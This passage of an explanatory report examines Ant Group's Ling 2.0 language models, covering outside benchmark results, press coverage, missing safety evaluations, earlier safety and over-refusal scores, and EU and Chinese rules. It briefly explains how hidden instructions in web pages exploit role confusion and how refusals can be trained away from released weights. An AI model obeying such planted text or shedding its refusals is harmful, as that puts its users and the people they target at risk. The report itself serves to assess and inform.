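The outside scores are close to those Ant Group published for the same tests, and often higher. The gap on LiveCodeBench may come from a different selection of problems, since the benchmark adds new ones over time. Ling-flash-2.0 scored almost ten points higher on AIME 2025 in the outside test than in Ant Group's. Nothing in these scores suggests that Ant Group inflated its own models' results, but they can't show whether it treated rival models fairly.

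The weak results are all on tests that Ant Group left out. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model acts as a phone company's support agent and has to use tools and talk a customer through a repair. Ling-1T completed a third of the tasks. Terminal-Bench Hard consists of difficult jobs on a computer's command line, and Ling-1T completed about one in nine. IFBench, like IFEval, measures how well a model follows precise instructions, but it uses less familiar ones. Ling-1T scored 86 on IFEval and 35 on IFBench, which suggests that its IFEval score is a poor guide to how well it follows instructions it has not seen before.

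On two of these three tests, the trillion-parameter Ling-1T scored barely higher than Ling-flash-2.0, which is a tenth of its size. Scale helped much more on a test of reasoning over long texts, where Ling-1T scored 37% and Ling-flash-2.0 scored 15%. Neither result is strong for models with an advertised context of 128K tokens. The Ling team's long-context chart shows Ling-mini-2.0 doing well at that length, but only at finding a single planted sentence, which is a much easier task.

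The firm's overall index is less useful than the separate tests. Opper lists Ling-1T at 9.2 points and LLMBase lists Ling-flash-2.0 at 15.7, which would make the smaller model far better, although it is behind or about level on every test in the table. The two figures probably come from different versions of the index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says version 4.0 replaced MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three of Ling-1T's better tests, with harder, work-related ones. When it changed the index again, Artificial Analysis (2026) warned that scores from the old and new versions were "not directly comparable".

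Individual tests show the series' progress since then more clearly. Design for Online's *inclusionAI*, a listing that also uses the firm's data, covers Ling-2.6-1T, the trillion-parameter successor from April 2026. The model scored 75.2% on GPQA-Diamond, only three points above Ling-1T, but 89.8% on τ²-Bench, up from 33%, and 56.9% on IFBench, up from 35%. Ant Group apparently spent the half-year after Ling-1T working on weaknesses that its launch benchmarks had mostly not covered.

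### Press and public reception

Much of the launch coverage repeated Ant Group's account. Digital Watch's *Ant Group launches trillion-parameter AI model Ling-1T* described the model's performance as "state-of-the-art" and cited the 70.42% AIME score. TMTPost's *Ant Group Unveils World’s Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model* was a little more careful, describing the model as "touted as" the largest and most powerful of its kind. Such articles show that the launch got attention, but they aren't additional evidence for the scores.

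In *Reasoning Without "Thinking"*, DeepLearning.AI credited Ling-1T with narrowing the gap between open and closed non-reasoning models and argued that its training "blurs the line between reasoning and non-reasoning models". It also noted that Ant Group had published only one agentic benchmark. It counted 22 first places in the 31 benchmarks available at launch, including every test of mathematics and reasoning. The technical report's longer table has five more rows but only one more first place. In that table, Ling-1T misses first place on two mathematics and reasoning tests, HMMT and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The launch comparison seems to have left both out.

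Even this article relied on Ant Group's scores, and it made mistakes about the method. It described "CoT-Evo", a method for evolving better reasoning examples for fine-tuning, instead of Ling-1T's Evo-CoT, which is a form of reinforcement learning. It also treated the 40% of "reasoning-dense" data late in pre-training as chain-of-thought text, but the figure covers mathematics and code in general.

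Public testing by users was also limited. Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, added Ling-flash-2.0 to its text ranking on 7 October 2025. Its log has no entry through late April 2026 for Ling-1T, the largest model, so the claims about that model's writing have not been checked this way. Comments on the models from named researchers or developers are hard to find, at least in English.

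Downloads are modest. In July 2026, the Ling-1T page on Hugging Face showed 2,434 for the previous month. Around the same time, inclusionAI's *Ling 2.6* collection showed about 1,290 for the newer Ling-2.6-1T and 7,640 for Ling-2.6-flash, which is roughly a tenth of the size. These counts reflect the hardware needed to run the models more than their quality, and they exclude anyone who used the models through a hosting service.

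## What the documents say and omit about safety

None of the four documents on Ling 2.0 contains a safety evaluation, meaning a test of whether a model gives harmful help, resists misuse, or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The technical report, *Every Activation Boosted*, covers 36 benchmarks for the finished models, none of which tests for harm. The model cards for Ling-1T, Ling-flash-2.0 and Ling-mini-2.0 have no safety sections. This was a change for Ant Group, whose Ling team had published safety scores for an earlier model in March 2025, seven months before the technical report.

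### What the team calls alignment

The Ling team uses "alignment" as a heading for four benchmarks of writing and conversation. AI safety researchers usually use the word to mean whether a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In Arena Hard, a language model judges answers to difficult requests. Writing Bench and Creative Writing v3 grade prose, and Multi-Challenge tests whether a model keeps track of a long conversation. A model could do well on all four and still write a convincing phishing email on request.

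HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built with doctors, is the closest the documents come to a test of harm. Its grading criteria include whether a model tells people to seek emergency care when they need it. inclusionAI names HealthBench in the Ling-flash-2.0 card but gives no score in the card's text, and the technical report omits it.

In the Ling-1T card, inclusionAI also credits the model with "exceptional efficiency and interpretability". Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces a given output, and it would help anyone checking the model for hidden faults. inclusionAI offers no evidence that Ling-1T is interpretable. Training pushes the model to put its reasoning in the visible answer, where users can read it. But the team did not test whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer, and the reward for brevity could teach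 it to omit some steps.

### Harm in the training process

Reinforcement learning rewards correct, concise and well-written answers, and the published criteria for open-ended requests do not include harm. Suppose someone asks for help tracking a former partner's movements, and the model writes seven useful plans and one refusal. The refusal would probably lose most of its comparisons under those criteria, and training would make refusals rarer. The judging model may have had unpublished instructions about harm, or the training requests may have included few dangerous ones.

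The training objective penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, so refusals learned during fine-tuning would tend to persist. However, *Every Activation Boosted* doesn't list refusals among the fine-tuning examples. It lists reasoning, general and industrial tasks, including empathetic conversation, medicine and finance, where a bad answer can hurt someone.

The account of data cleaning also describes no filter for dangerous content. The team removed adverts, embedded links and text full of symbols from web pages, and repaired broken tables. It then used other models to select pages by quality, educational level and density of knowledge. A clear, detailed article on making explosives could score well on all three. The code filters checked syntax, style and difficulty, and well-written malware could pass them.

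The team also does not describe removing personal data. It rebuilt the history of software projects from public GitHub records, including developers' discussions, and such records often contain names and email addresses. The "decontamination" it mentions is the removal of benchmark questions from the training data, which helps keep test scores valid but does not protect privacy.

In the technical report, the word "safety" refers to numerical accuracy during training. The team built an "FP8 Training Safeguard System" to watch for errors caused by FP8, a compact number format. The system tracks how many values become zero when converted to FP8, and how closely values match the originals after being converted to FP8 and back. The team writes that it can now "quantify low-precision training safety as measurable indicators". These checks protect an expensive training run and are unrelated to what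 the finished model will help someone do.

### The stated limitations

In the technical report, the team names largely the same limitations as in the Ling-1T card, plus the length and depth of reasoning. All of them concern capability. The nearest thing to an admission about safety is in the Ling-1T card, where inclusionAI warns under "Instruction and identity issues" that "occasional deviations or role confusion may occur". It gives no examples and no estimate of how often this happens.

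The heading suggests that the model sometimes gets its own name or maker wrong, a common fault in models trained on text that other models wrote. The sample code for both smaller models starts by telling the model that it is Ling, created by inclusionAI, which would help. Role confusion could also mean that the model loses track of who is speaking, which is more serious. Such a model may treat text in a web page as an order from its user, and attackers exploit this weakness by hiding instructions in pages and documents. The team reports no test for this weakness, although it plans to make future models more "autonomous".

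The cards' sample code also includes a setting, "trust_remote_code", that lets Python code from the model's repository run on the user's computer. The cards don't warn users about this. New model designs often need the setting, but a careful user would read the code first or run it in isolation.

### The safety tests of March 2025

The earlier results are in *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the Ling team's report on Ling-Lite and the 290-billion-parameter Ling-Plus. The team ran four tests, two for harmful answers and two for needless refusals:

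- Arena Safety has 803 questions drawn at random from real chatbot conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as risky. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers.
- CValues has 1,711 multiple-choice questions about responsible behaviour in a Chinese context.
- XSTest has 250 harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake.
- OR-Bench-Hard has about 1,000 more difficult questions of the same kind. GPT-4o judged whether the model had refused on both this test and XSTest.

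The figures below are the percentage of safe answers for the first two tests and the percentage of questions not refused for the other two. Higher is better on all four.

| Model | Arena Safety | CValues | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Plus | 89.50 | 96.09 | 98.40 | 90.24 | 93.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.50 | 96.26 | 98.80 | 77.15 | 91.18 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 75.50 | 96.26 | 97.20 | 91.96 | 90.23 |
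| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.50 | 93.52 | 100.00 | 60.11 | 83.53 |

Ling-Plus has the best average, and the team concludes that it best balances safety and refusal. Qwen scores higher on the two safety tests alone, averaging 94.4 to Ling-Plus's 92.8. Ling-Plus has the higher overall average because that figure depends heavily on OR-Bench-Hard, where it refuses far fewer harmless questions than Qwen. Fewer such refusals help users, and safety tests alone don't measure this, since a model can score perfectly on them by refusing everything.

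The tests were also fairly easy. Ling-Plus gave unsafe answers to about one in ten risky questions, even though the questions came from ordinary users, with no systematic attempt to break the model's defences. CValues measures whether a model can pick the responsible option from a list, which is easier than acting responsibly. None of the four tests covers dangerous skills, such as hacking or weapons design, or how a model behaves when it controls software.

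The reporting also has small problems. None of the four Arena Safety scores corresponds to a whole number of safe answers out of the 803 questions the team describes, but all four do with 200 questions, so the team may have used a smaller sample. The table is also captioned as covering Ling-Lite, the model closest in size to Ling-mini-2.0, but it has results only for Ling-Plus.

Even so, these safety tests had published scores and named rivals. The March report also describes two training measures that the Ling 2.0 report does not mention. The team removed "toxic or undesirable content" from the pre-training data and made harmlessness one of the aims of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

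The March scores are weak evidence about Ling 2.0, which had new training data and a different post-training method. They do show that the team had the knowledge and tools to run such tests. *Every Activation Boosted* cites the March report for its method of handling sudden jumps in training loss, but doesn't mention the report's safety results.

### What other developers published

OpenAI and Moonshot published safety tests for two of the rival models in the Ling team's comparisons. OpenAI described trying to fine-tune the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, for dangerous work in biology and hacking, to see how much someone misusing it could do. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes attacks designed to draw out harmful, private or insecure content. DeepSeek also added a safety assessment to the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in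 September 2025.

The three developers tested different things, so their results don't form a common standard. But by October 2025, the documentation for large open models, including those from Chinese companies, normally included a safety section, and Ant Group had included one itself in March.

### Training compute and the EU threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate such models, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, before the first Ling 2.0 release.

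Ant Group does not give a figure for Ling-1T's training compute, but the technical report has enough information for an estimate. Training takes about six operations per activated parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Pre-training and mid-training together used 20.75 trillion tokens. For Ling-1T, this gives

6 × 51 billion × 20.75 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

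| Model | Activated parameters | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 1.4 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 6.1 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| Ling-1T | 51 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

This estimate therefore puts Ling-1T at a little under two-thirds of the threshold. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the computation used to write synthetic training data, and part of the work of the attention layers, which adds roughly 5% for passages of 4,000 tokens. Together these would have to add about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half of the estimated total, for the model to reach the threshold. Ant Group has not published how much computation these took, so Ling-1T was probably, but not certainly, below the threshold.

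This seems to conflict with the team's remark that trillion-scale training goes "beyond" 10²⁵ operations. In the model card, inclusionAI similarly describes its design as suited to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Both passages read more like descriptions of the team's planned scale than counts of the operations Ling-1T used.

Because Ling-1T is sparse, it took far less compute to train than a dense model with a trillion parameters, which would have needed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on the same text, twelve times the threshold. If the team's claim of sevenfold efficiency holds at this scale, which it has not tested directly, Ling-1T performs like a dense model trained with about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold based on compute alone becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other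 grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users.

Below the threshold, the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model only to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy or the summary. None of the four Ling documents contains a copyright policy. The technical report describes the kinds of data the team used, but doesn't use the Commission's template for the summary. Ant Group could have met both duties elsewhere, and neither would have required it to test Ling-1T for harm.

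### Chinese rules and private testing

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Publishing weights for download therefore does not seem to trigger these duties by itself, though offering a public chatbot built on the same weights could.

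The missing results don't prove that Ant Group did no testing. If it used a Ling 2.0 model in a public service in China, it would probably have had to assess that service, but not to publish the results. The team may also have reused the toxicity filter from its March pipeline without mentioning it. But the technical report is detailed enough to cover the repair of broken tables in web pages, so lack of space is a poor explanation for leaving out safety tests. Without published results, anyone deciding whether to use the models has to assume they are untested for safety.

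Safety results for related models would not establish how Ling-1T behaves either. The thinking model Ring-1T shares a base with Ling-1T but had different post-training, the stage in which a model mostly learns when to refuse requests. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on Ring-1T, presents three main advances in its conclusion, all aimed at making reinforcement learning stable and efficient at Ring-1T's scale.

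Ant Group has since released the Sing-Guard and SingGuard-NSFA collections on inclusionAI's Hugging Face page. Their names suggest a safety purpose, because developers often use "guard" for a separate model that screens requests and answers, as Meta does with Llama Guard. Such a filter can make a hosted service safer, but people who download Ling-1T can leave it out. The three Ling 2.0 cards don't recommend any filter.

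### The case for and against releasing the weights

Supporters of open weights argue that anyone can run the missing tests. Outsiders do not need Ant Group's permission to try attacks on the models, measure how often they refuse, or examine their internals for the causes of a failure. They could also use the pre-training checkpoints that inclusionAI released for Ling-mini-2.0 to study when a dangerous ability first appears. Outsiders testing a closed model usually see only its answers, and the company can change the model between tests.

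This argument is strongest for the smallest model, since Ling-1T needs more hardware than many academic groups have available. Results from the small model may not apply to larger ones, which can contain more information about dangerous subjects and also be better at detecting harmful requests.

The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. If a tester finds a serious fault in a hosted model, the company can fix it, add a filter or switch the model off. Ant Group can publish a corrected Ling-1T, but every existing copy will keep working as before. Users can also remove a model's refusals with further training, often at little cost. For the two smaller models, inclusionAI offers base versions that have not been trained to refuse requests, so users don't need to do this.

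How much this matters depends on what Ling-1T added to the models already available. It scored higher than Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on many benchmarks, but mostly by modest margins, and people could already download both. Its release in October 2025 therefore probably added little danger. That is a guess based on general benchmarks. Ant Group could have gathered better evidence by testing for dangerous abilities before the release, while it could still withhold the model.
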